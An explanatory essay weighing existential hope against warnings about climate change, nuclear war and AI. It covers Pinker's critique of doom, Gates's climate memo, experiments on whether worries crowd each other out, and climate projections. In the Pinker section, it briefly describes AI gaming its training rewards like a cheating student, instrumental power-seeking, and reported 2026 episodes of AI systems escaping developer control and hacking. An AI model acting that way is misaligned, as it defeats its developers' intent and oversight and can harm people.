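# Should we stop worrying about climate change, nuclear war and AI catastrophe and hope for very good futures instead?

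## What would it mean to stop worrying about catastrophe and hope for a very good future?

Scholars of existential risk study dangers such as nuclear war, severe climate change and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Existential risk is roughly the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what its future could have been. A smaller literature considers the opposite possibility, a future far better than the present. Some of its writers want to add hope to the warnings, while others want fewer warnings. They disagree about how people should feel and how they should use their time and money when nobody knows which future is coming.

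The strongest case for turning from catastrophe to hope is compatible with the dangers being real. *What if the future could actually be good?*, from the newsletter Existential Hope, argues that very good outcomes are possible but not guaranteed, and that what people choose to study and work on affects whether they happen. *I have no future* (2025), an article on climate "doomism" in Environmental Sociology, argues that despair undermines action and harms mental health. Allison Duettmann, who founded the website existentialhope.com, told Conn (2018), in *Planning for Existential Hope*, that many projects identify threats to human existence while very few offer guidance towards anything better. If these claims are right, people could do more good by moving some of their time from studying threats to working out what to aim for, even if they think nuclear war is as likely as before. Duettmann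 called this change a move from fatalism to "intelligent optimism" (quoted in Moore 2018), and she wanted practical tools to go with it.

The step about despair is the weak one, because evidence that fatalism does harm is not by itself evidence that warnings do. Fatalists think nothing will help, whereas people usually give warnings because they think something will.

### Worry, attention and effort

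"Stop worrying" could mean giving up any of three things: the anxious feeling (worry), the habit of thinking about a danger (attention), or the work and money that go into reducing it (effort). A person can easily give up one and keep another. Imagine a retired teacher who stopped reading about nuclear war last year and now rarely thinks about it, but still donates monthly to an arms-control group. She has given up attention and probably some worry, but no effort. Her nephew has worry and attention without effort, since he reads everything about nuclear war and sleeps badly but has never donated.

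There is some evidence that worry and attention also separate in real cases, not just invented ones. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment to test whether people have a limited capacity for worry, so that a new fear pushes out old ones. It tracked self-reported worry and attention, along with Twitter and news coverage, in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 took up more of people's worry and attention, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about it did not. Consistent with this, *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues) surveyed a panel of 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that concern about the climate had diminished.

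*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) suggests the opposite. Tweets about climate change contained less fear and anxiety during surges of COVID-19, most clearly in 2020 and less so in the next two years. Tweets are a rough guide to what people feel, so the conflict between the findings may be smaller than it looks, but the question remains open.

If attention is limited, the proposal has some support, because time spent thinking about nuclear war leaves less for other things, perhaps including good futures. That last step is an extrapolation, since the studies concern threats crowding out other threats. But if people don't worry less when they pay less attention, someone who looks away from a danger may stay just as uneasy and know less about it.

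### Hope and optimism

Hope is a weaker attitude than everyday talk suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) sets out the standard philosophical account, on which hoping for something means wanting it and believing it possible but not certain, with no minimum probability. An optimist also thinks the outcome is more likely than not, or at least likelier than other people think. A patient can hope for a miraculous cure while putting her affairs in order, without being an optimist.

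A person can hope for a very good future and still think catastrophe is more likely. In *Hopeful pessimism*, Mara van der Lugt recommends roughly this combination for an age of climate change, and considers the constant calls for optimism a mistake.

Hoping does not remove the fear, either. Seneca thought that hope and fear go together because both belong to a mind in suspense about the future, and he advised giving up both and attending to the present. Descartes also held that hope and anxiety always accompany each other. Anyone who proposes to keep the hope and drop the fear has to explain how, since both arise from the same uncertainty.

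Two people may want an outcome equally and rate its chances the same, yet one hopes while the other despairs. The philosopher Ariel Meirav pressed this objection to the standard account of hope, which doesn't explain the difference. Andrew Chignell answers that the hopeful person tends to focus on the outcome as something possible, and the despairing person on how improbable it is. If he is right, turning to hope mainly means redirecting attention without changing beliefs about the odds, as the strongest form of the proposal requires.

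Philip Pettit's answer would be more dangerous here. He thinks substantial hope means acting as if the desired outcome were going to happen or had a good chance. A government that hoped for peace in this way would act as if peace were more secure than it believed, and might cut its precautions. Adrienne Martin replies that hopeful people do not usually behave like that, but accept the odds as they are and judge them good enough to try.

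Psychologists often measure a different kind of hope, which Charles Snyder influentially defined as a sense of determination to meet one's goals and a sense that there are ways to reach them. A person could score high on both without having any view about the future of humanity.

### Expected value, catastrophe and eucatastrophe

To compare catastrophes with very good futures, writers in this field mostly use expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose a free and prosperous future is worth 100 and the alternative is worth nothing. The world starts with a 90% chance of the good outcome; then a dictatorship takes over the whole planet, and the chance drops to 5%. (The numbers are invented.)

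Before: 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 0 = 90

After: 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0 = 5

A global catastrophe usually means an event that kills a large share of humanity, often set at 10% or more, but from which recovery is possible. An existential catastrophe destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and extinction is the clearest case. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but whether it was also existential would depend on its effects over the following centuries. The dictatorship might kill hardly anyone and still be existential, because expected value falls from 90 to 5. Extinction has a value of zero on this scale. Futures worse than extinction, such as one of permanent mass torture, are called "very bad futures" and have negative values.

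The definition by expected value comes from Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a four-page report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They first consider the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. In their counterexample, Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth, its surveillance makes rebellion impossible, and it lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everybody dies. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, but most of the damage came earlier, when the regime made its control permanent.

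Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it as a risk that threatens either premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. The regime destroys that potential on the day it takes over, so his definition covers this case. The definition is harder to apply to Example B, where the regime is the same except that humanity has a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that this takeover is an existential catastrophe, since there is every reason to prevent it. But if people later escape, it is odd to call it one, because the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential is not all or nothing, and they replace it with expected value. In the invented numbers, the takeover is one catastrophe because expected value falls from 90 to 5, and if the chance of escape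 later disappears, the fall from 5 to 0 is a second.

Now suppose that humanity escapes and its prospects recover, so that expected value jumps from 5 back to 90. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event like this, which leaves much more expected value after it than before, an existential eucatastrophe. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better in fairy tales. The most likely real example Cotton-Barratt and Ord give is the origin of life. They call the chance of a eucatastrophe existential hope, so in their report the phrase means a probability rather than a feeling.

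An escape from danger counts as a eucatastrophe even if it only restores the old prospects. So does getting past any "great filter", Robin Hanson's term for a step that life is unlikely to survive or complete. Coming through a century that was very likely to end in nuclear war would therefore be a eucatastrophe, and the people who brought it about might have spent their whole careers working on danger. Where survival is already likely, securing it gains little. If the good future is worth 100, raising its chance from 90% to certainty raises expected value only from 90 to 100. A large gain then has to come from making the good future better, say by raising its value from 100 to 500. William MacAskill's two-factor model of Surviving and Flourishing separates these two sources of gain.

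The definitions have known difficulties. "Value" stands for whatever is worth caring about, and the probabilities are meant to be objective ones, which nobody can look up. A reply on Anders Sandberg's blog, *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, adds that some distributions of possible outcomes have no defined expected value, because the extremes are too large for the average to converge. Cutting off the better half of such a distribution is plainly a loss, but expected value cannot measure it. The reply suggests comparing whole distributions to see whether probability has shifted towards worse outcomes. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) still treated the choice between lost expected value and lost potential as an open question. For climate, nuclear and AI risks, the rival definitions will mostly agree, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction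 risk" wherever that term is enough.

They advise people to seek eucatastrophes as well as avoid catastrophes. They describe two strategies already in use. One is to identify and avert specific threats, and the other is to steer towards a world well prepared for whatever obstacles come. They give the second as an example of increasing existential hope, and it still involves a good deal of thinking about obstacles. Nothing in the report supports dropping the warnings. They also don't say how effort should be divided, and their matching definitions don't settle that question.

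### Four positions

One option is to drop the warnings about catastrophe. Steven Pinker and other critics of doom come closest to this position. A person could stop only worrying about catastrophe and paying attention to it, or could also stop working to prevent it, which would do far more harm if the warnings are right. Many people who dislike doom don't go nearly that far. *An end to doomerism*, written by an environmental scientist for Big Think, says that doomerism does real harm but insists that optimists need criticism.

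Another answer is to care equally about very good and very bad futures. This rests on the symmetric view that a good counts for as much as an equally large bad. Someone who holds this view wouldn't necessarily split their spending equally, because they would put each dollar wherever it adds the most expected value, and that could be nuclear risk every time.

A third group gives priority to preventing catastrophe. Some do so because extinction or the lock-in of a terrible regime probably could not be undone, whereas a missed opportunity may come again. Others hold a downside-focused view, on which preventing very bad outcomes matters more in practice than securing very good ones. People can hold either view and still be hopeful. Conn, writing for the risk-focused Future of Life Institute, explained that it works on existential risks because it has confidence in the future beyond them.

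The last position is to keep paying attention to danger but lead with hope. It is largely a view about motivation, so a person can combine it with equal care or with putting catastrophe first. The main organisation behind it is the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit founded in 1986. Its programme page, *Existential Hope*, criticises how much of today's attention goes to threats, and offers a podcast and seven fellowships a year in response. But *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023), a report on a workshop in San Francisco, calls for a balanced approach that recognises both risks and opportunities.

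The scenarios from that workshop lack detail. One has a "true truth system", fewer wars within ten years and a thriving world economy within fifty, but little explanation of how any of this would happen. Foresight's later work is more useful. *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents two pathways to 2035, one built on controllable AI tools with limited agency and the other on decentralised, defensive technology, each with timelines, tensions and enabling conditions. It presents them for criticism, not as predictions, and includes forecasting questions. Funding also passes between the camps. The Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *Foresight Institute* (2026), lists a recommended $485,000 to expand the hope programme.

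S. J. Beard (2025), a philosopher who spent a decade at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reaches a similar view in *Existential Hope*. CSER's notice for one of Beard's talks, *Finding existential hope*, calls the risk "very real" and proposes to focus on the opportunities of hope "rather than the anxieties of existential risk". Of the three things one might give up (worry, attention and effort), this proposal gives up only worry. According to Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, Beard's hope grows out of the courage to face problems, the curiosity to understand them and the compassion to work on them with others, and is not a cheerful disposition.

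Beard is warier than Foresight's scenario writers of aiming for a fixed end state. In the Foresight Institute podcast *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, Beard discusses the danger of aiming at a "happy ever after" state and argues that gradual improvement, with each generation making the world a little better, is safer. Cherry also reports Beard's conclusion that the forces threatening humanity as a whole are already oppressing its most vulnerable members. If so, preventing catastrophe and building a better future would involve much of the same work.

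## Who says the warnings should be set aside, and for what reasons?

The best-known case against warnings of catastrophe comes from Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* describes the world's progress in health, wealth and safety, and he adapted part of it into an essay for the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail. Pinker would drop the talk of doom and the warnings about a list of exotic threats, including annihilation by AI. He still calls climate change and nuclear war real threats that are nowhere near solved, and he supports carbon pricing, zero-carbon energy, taking nuclear forces off alert and eventually eliminating them.

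### Pinker's case against doom

Pinker argues that warning people about terrible risks can do more harm than prompting a few needless precautions, because false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. American fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. George W. Bush justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons.

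These examples show that a false alarm can do great harm, but they don't help anyone decide which alarms to ignore. Both alarms were about nuclear weapons, a danger Pinker wants people to keep taking seriously, and both were about what an enemy might do, which is a reason to arm or attack. When everyone faces the same danger, as with fallout from nuclear tests, a warning gives governments a reason to cooperate, and Pinker counts the handling of atmospheric testing among the world's successes. Warnings about AI include both kinds, since the warning that rivals will build it first is a reason to race, while the warning that nobody will be able to control it is a reason to slow down.

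Pinker also thinks that humanity has limited resources, brainpower and capacity for anxiety. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can picture it, so a robot uprising and a nuclear war may seem equally probable to someone who can imagine both. Adding exotic scenarios to the list of threats therefore makes the real ones feel less urgent.

He considers fatalism the greatest harm, because if humanity is doomed anyway, nobody has a reason to give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim and that people therefore have to focus on looking after themselves and those they love. This is weak evidence that such people withdraw from public action, because the survey can't show that the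 belief caused the attitude, and someone can look after her family and still vote for arms control.

In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, the philosopher Émile Torres replies to the book chapter passage by passage, accusing Pinker of attacking straw men and taking at least two quotations completely out of context. When Torres repeated the charge in Salon, the biologist Jerry Coyne published Pinker's answer on his blog, in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Coyne was unimpressed by the complaints about quotations and thought Pinker and Torres simply had different opinions about AI.

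The dispute over data matters more than the one over quotations. Pinker repeats the suggestion that fear of collapse is a major reason Americans aren't happier, but Torres looked for empirical support and found none. Torres adds that fear can cripple people but can also be a great motivator. Pinker's claim that few writers on technological risk think about the psychological effects of their warnings is also doubtful, since Torres lists several who have.

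Pinker's last objection is to the probabilities experts give for catastrophes. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the catastrophes, so an expert's probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 is only a measure of how confident the expert feels. Fitting a curve to past wars or cyberattacks doesn't help much, because the largest events are so rare that the data stray from the curve. Pinker expects the guesses to be too high because bad and vivid outcomes come easily to mind, and because people who predict doom seem serious while calm people seem naive.

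But if nobody knows the probabilities, Pinker doesn't know that the exotic ones are tiny. He calls them "minuscule or unknown", and a great deal depends on which. Suppose one expert puts the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people at 1 in 10, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. (The numbers are invented.) The expected deaths are:

1/10 × 8 billion = 800 million

1/10,000 × 8 billion = 800,000

The two figures are far too far apart to set a budget by, but even the lower one would justify some work. *Big bang, low bar* defends the general principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. The paper replies to a Nature editorial calling for an end to talk of AI doomsday.

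The complaint that the probabilities are guesses also applies to nuclear war. No two countries have ever fought a full nuclear exchange, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequency, yet Pinker still lists it as a threat. Doubt about numbers therefore can't be his reason for treating AI differently, and he has to rely on his arguments about AI itself.

### Pinker's two arguments about AI

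Pinker compares the fear of AI to the fear of the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that many experts expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. He considers two stories about how AI might destroy humanity and argues against each.

Pinker argues that people who fear machines will want power are confusing intelligence with dominance. He says the two go together in humans because of how humans evolved, but an intelligence that people design needn't come with "ruthless megalomania".

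He is right that being clever doesn't make a system want to rule, but the usual argument for AI risk doesn't depend on such a desire. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a system might take power as a means to something else. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* repeats the common comparison to a construction crew that kicks over an anthill on the site of a skyscraper without hating ants.

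Pinker's contrast between designed and evolved minds has also become less convincing. Engineers train a modern AI model on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward the behaviour they want, rather than programming that behaviour line by line. This is closer to breeding a dog than to designing a machine. It doesn't prove that such a system will seek power, but there is no written design that anyone could inspect to confirm that it won't.

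In the other story, an AI destroys people while pursuing a goal they gave it. Pinker thinks this requires two absurd assumptions. People would have to be gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The AI would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet make elementary mistakes about what people meant.

Events have made the first assumption look less absurd. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) discusses several episodes in which AI systems seemed to escape their developers' control and went on hacking sprees. The column blames the humans, who encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. This is meant to reassure, but it weakens Pinker's argument, which relied on capable engineers being careful. Pinker's advice about a "Doomsday Computer" was not to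 build one. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, an earlier reply to him, objected that people might create a dangerous system without intending or foreseeing it.

The assumption about blunders isn't necessary. A student offered a prize for high marks may understand that her teacher wants her to learn, and still cheat. An AI could likewise understand what its developers wanted and still pursue whatever its training rewarded.

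None of this shows that AI will cause extinction, and the systems in those episodes were very far from controlling the universe. Leaders of AI companies have since called for a collective slowdown. This looks like the ordinary problem-solving that Pinker trusts, but it came amid the kind of warnings he wanted to set aside.

Sceptics in 2026 mostly use other arguments. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, told readers to treat predictions of AI extinction as "prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. The Los Angeles Times reports that he and his colleagues had examined three possible routes to extinction (nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering) and concluded that anyone attempting one would face significant constraints, but they could not rule out extinction. Vermeer's argument is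 a more careful version of Pinker's point about guesses, and it supports giving the forecasts less weight but not ignoring the danger.

Others question who benefits from the warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction, and he wants people to challenge it. The technology critic Paris Marx makes a similar case in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Companies may well gain from making their products sound all-powerful. But one of the warnings that set off the 2026 debate came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, and another appeared in a leaked prospectus for the company's sale of shares. Companies use a prospectus to tell investors what could go wrong, so a warning there is unlikely to be a sales pitch.

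Stephen Messer comes closest to recommending hope instead of fear. In *The death of humanity* (2026), he says that a "magical age" is coming, not the death of humanity, and that everyone who predicts doom is selling something. One could say the same of people who promise a magical age, but a speaker's motives don't determine whether a prediction is true.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

Many critics in the AI debate make an argument similar to Pinker's finite-budget argument, saying that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The Nature editorial made this argument in 2023. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, so did the UK House of Lords, which thought the apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

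Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes by how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened.

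The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for running many tests.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
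| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one figure in the last three rows is negative, whereas all of them should be if extinction talk distracted people from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the result narrowly missed significance after correction, and the effect did not reappear in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, the extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Whatever they had read, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

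So a few alarming headlines don't seem to make people less concerned about other problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, arguing that one worry about AI usually reinforces another, so people should generally assume that claims of distraction are false. The experiments don't establish that much, because they measured ratings after a single short reading, and years of extinction coverage could have a different effect.

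They also compared one AI worry with another, whereas Pinker was concerned that worry about AI would make climate change and nuclear war seem less urgent. The COVID-19 studies are closer to his claim because they compared separate threats. In those studies, people's attention to climate change fell, but they mostly stayed as worried about it as before. On that evidence, Pinker is probably wrong that people have a limited budget of anxiety, though he may be right if the limit is on attention.

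Warnings about AI extinction could also take money and political time away from present harms. A minister who spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on data-centre pollution. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps in the argument that institutions are distracted. One version of that argument holds that extinction talk increases hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success caused the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. It takes the lobbying of technology executives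 more seriously, since executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms. But critics would still have to show that extinction talk made those executives prominent.

### Bill Gates and the climate "doomsday"

Bill Gates applied the budget argument to climate funding. In *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo of 28 October 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, Gates (2025) rejected the "doomsday view" that climate change will soon devastate civilisation and that nothing matters more than limiting the rise in temperature. He expected warming of 2°C to 3°C by 2100, with serious consequences, especially in the poorest countries, but not "humanity's demise". He thought the doomsday outlook was making people focus too much on near-term emissions goals and diverting money from better ways to improve lives.

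He wanted more money for health and agriculture in poor countries. His main example was Gavi, a fund that buys vaccines. It had spent $22 billion since 2000 and prevented 19 million deaths, at a little under $1,200 per life, but its budget for the next five years was going to be 25% smaller than for the past five. He also cited research from the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab, in which projected deaths from climate change fell by more than half once the expected economic growth of poor countries was counted. He inferred that faster growth would save still more people, and that development is therefore a way of adapting to climate change.

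Gates still supported work on emissions. He called every tenth of a degree of avoided warming "hugely beneficial" and asked governments to protect funding for clean technology. He wanted innovation to remove the extra cost of clean cement, steel, jet fuel and other products. But he told reporters that he would accept another 0.1 degree of warming to eradicate malaria, according to SDG News' *Bill Gates to World Leaders* (2025).

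Climate scientists responded within days, several of them in a discussion on 4 November recorded in Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025). Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University agreed that climate change won't end humanity. She called the doomsday view a straw man because she had never seen a scientific paper predicting that climate change would cause human extinction in this century or the next couple. Daniel Swain of the University of California objected that a great many bad things lie between "no problem" and the end of the world.

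Hayhoe's main criticism was that Gates treats poverty, hunger, disease and climate change as separate problems and puts climate change last. She thinks climate change makes the other three worse. A drought, for example, can undo years of progress on child nutrition.

Zeke Hausfather, a scientist at the research group Berkeley Earth, sympathised with Gates over cuts to foreign aid but rejected the idea that climate spending was to blame. He said the world spent about $2 trillion on clean energy in a year, mostly in middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. If the US government cut support for renewables, he argued, it wouldn't send the savings to health programmes abroad. He accepted that some of the money now spent on cutting emissions in the poorest countries might do more good if it went to adaptation or disease.

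That concession narrows the dispute. Gates was writing largely about aid, which has never reached 1% of rich countries' budgets and is shrinking. Within a fixed aid budget, a dollar for a solar farm may be a dollar less for vaccines. That trade-off doesn't hold across the whole $2 trillion, so his argument doesn't extend that far. Hayhoe's point about holes in the bucket doesn't remove the trade-off within aid, since someone still has to decide how much to spend on patching the holes and how much on filling the bucket.

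The climate scholar Mike Hulme, who wrote *Climate Change Isn't Everything*, said he fully agreed with the memo's three truths. In *Three Tough Truths About Climate* (2025), he regards climate change as a real risk but not an existential one, and thinks global temperature is a poor policy target. The economist Gernot Wagner, in *How to Measure Climate Progress*, compared the memo to a Rorschach test because anyone could quote the parts they liked.

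Gates's memo does little to support turning from catastrophe to very good futures. He wants to move money from a slowly growing danger to people who are dying now, and he would judge the move by lives saved. A vaccine programme is worth funding whether or not humanity has a very good future.

### The US government and AI

American leaders have been the most powerful people to set aside warnings about AI. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He accepted that some safety concerns should remain but said that focus matters, which is a version of the finite-budget argument.

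In September 2026, Axios reported that President Donald Trump had rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" the technology. He also signed an accord with leading technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, so he didn't dismiss the risks entirely. But the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

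Vance's reasons were mostly growth, jobs and keeping America's lead. Those are reasons to want AI, but they don't make it less likely to go wrong. If anything, a government that expects to gain a great deal from a technology should want to know early whether it is dangerous.

### Would anyone drop all three?

Much of the recent writing that sounds like a rejection of doom is milder than that. The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* popularised the word "apocaloptimist", a blend of "apocalyptic" and "optimist". According to The Bulwark's *How to Be Optimistic About the AI Apocalypse*, the film veers between terror and hope, and its co-director Daniel Roher uses the word near the end. Oliver Burkeman had already titled a 2020 essay on climate change in New Philosopher *Apocaloptimism*. An apocaloptimist takes both catastrophe and a good future seriously, so the label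 suits people who would keep the warnings and add some hope.

Madsen Pirie expects this century to be perhaps the most creative in human history, but his *Reasons to be cheerful in an age of extraordinary technological progress* still lists global warming among the urgent challenges. He objects to despair, which he considers inaccurate and useless.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* discusses why so many people have expected technology to destroy civilisation. They have feared nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and AI, and civilisation is still here. According to the essay, the public had no such fear in the early Industrial Revolution, or even in the later nineteenth century, when trains and electric light were changing daily life. Some intellectuals worried then that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The fear spread only after the First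 World War, when writers across the West began to argue that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation.

A history like this can explain why people find doom believable, but it can't show that a given prediction is false, and the essay accepts that each one needs separate evaluation. Its first case is a reason not to dismiss them all, because some of the people who feared the next war correctly predicted that aircraft would bomb cities indiscriminately, although they overestimated what the bombing would achieve. The survival of civilisation so far is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an earlier prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to notice, so survivors will always find that every such prediction failed, whether the risk was low or their ancestors were lucky.

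It is hard to find anyone who argues for ignoring climate change, nuclear war and AI together. *Another doomsday missed* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) mocks climate summits, AI scares and government advice to stockpile food, but the columnist says they are "all for emergency prepping" and never claims that the dangers are unreal. A writer in The American Conservative comes closer. He learned to distrust apocalyptic talk after practising hiding under his school desk from Soviet missiles and later hearing that climate change would wipe everyone out. But when he looked into how AI might cause extinction, he found some of the answers more plausible than he had expected. He says he is still sceptical, but "that is changing".

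## How likely and how severe are climate, nuclear and AI catastrophes?

Climate change, nuclear war and AI could each plausibly cause a global catastrophe, but the case that any of them could kill everyone is much weaker. People arguing about doom often confuse the two outcomes. A disaster that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, with more deaths than any event in recorded history, but it would leave more than seven billion people alive. Most people who have made estimates think AI is the most likely of the three to cause human extinction.

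The 10% threshold is partly arbitrary. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) call a loss of 10% of the world's population "global decimation" and reserve "global catastrophic risk" for a loss of 25%, which today would be about two billion people. They chose the two figures to separate losses that have a historical precedent from losses that don't.

### Climate change

The October 2026 edition of the UN Environment Programme's annual report on greenhouse gas policies and pledges projects warming of 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 if current policies continue, and more after that (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). Warming would reach 2.6°C if countries kept their latest pledges and then made similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C (Daily Sabah,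 *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*).

Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London who helped to write the UNEP report, describes 2.8°C as the level that current policies keep warming below. UNEP normally gives figures of this kind a 66% chance of not being exceeded, so under current policies there is about a one-in-three chance that warming will exceed 2.8°C this century.

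Projected warming fell for some years. Under current policies, UNEP expected 3.1°C in its 2024 report and up to 2.8°C in its 2025 report, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). Emissions growth has also slowed, from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). But the projection if countries fully meet their pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C in 2026. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the report, told reporters that it rose because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and researchers had revised past emissions upwards.

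Nobody knows how many people would die at 2.8°C. Most of the routes to catastrophe that Kemp and colleagues describe involve the effects of heat on food supplies, weak states and the climate itself. They worry more about several disasters arriving together than about any single one. A cyclone might knock out a region's electricity just before a heatwave in which people need air conditioning to survive. Crop failures, financial losses and war could also spread from country to country, as the banking crisis of 2007–2008 did.

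They also describe climate change as a "latent risk", meaning one that does little harm until something else goes wrong. A country might cope with hotter summers in peacetime but be unable to feed itself after a nuclear war. The resulting deaths would be hard to assign to one cause, so assessing climate change and nuclear war separately will probably understate the danger from climate change.

About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf Coast. Under a scenario with fairly high emissions and high population growth, around 2 billion people would live in such places by 2070. Many of those places are in countries that are already politically fragile. This is a projection of exposure to heat, and it doesn't show how many of the 2 billion would die, move away or adapt.

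#### Tipping points

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Thawing permafrost, for instance, releases carbon dioxide and methane, which cause more warming and more thawing. Kemp and colleagues are particularly worried about a cascade, in which crossing one threshold makes crossing another more likely. In their most extreme example, some simulations suggest that certain low clouds could break up, adding about 8°C of warming, at carbon dioxide levels the world might approach by 2100. They call such effects largely speculative.

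Some climate tipping points are close, but not all of the closest would take effect quickly. In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) estimated that the most likely threshold for losing the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets is about 1.5°C, but that the ice would take centuries or millennia to disappear. Sea levels would rise by several metres and flood many of the world's major cities, but people would have time to move away. Most tropical coral reefs could die within a decade or so of passing a similar threshold, which would be a terrible loss but not a threat to civilisation.

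Bringing the temperature back down wouldn't undo all of this. On UNEP's lowest remaining pathway, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That return would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, or about eight years of current emissions, and nobody knows whether this is possible. In a Health Policy Watch article on a separate UN report about overshoot, one expert warns that species would be gone even if warming returned to 1.5°C, and that the "collapse of habitability" has already begun on some low-lying islands.

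#### Is the worst case plausible?

Kemp and colleagues argued that scientists study warming of 3°C or more too little, given how likely it is. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that such cases deserve study but thought they already got plenty. They found that the highest-emission scenarios, which many researchers now consider implausible, made up about half the scenario mentions in the impacts sections of recent reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

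The same objection applies to the projection of 2 billion people in extreme heat, which assumes that the world has no climate policy and still relies heavily on coal in 2100. Burgess and colleagues preferred a scenario with a likely range of 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100, for which economists project damage of about 2% to 15% of world output. They add that income per person more than doubles in most countries, even on pessimistic assumptions about growth.

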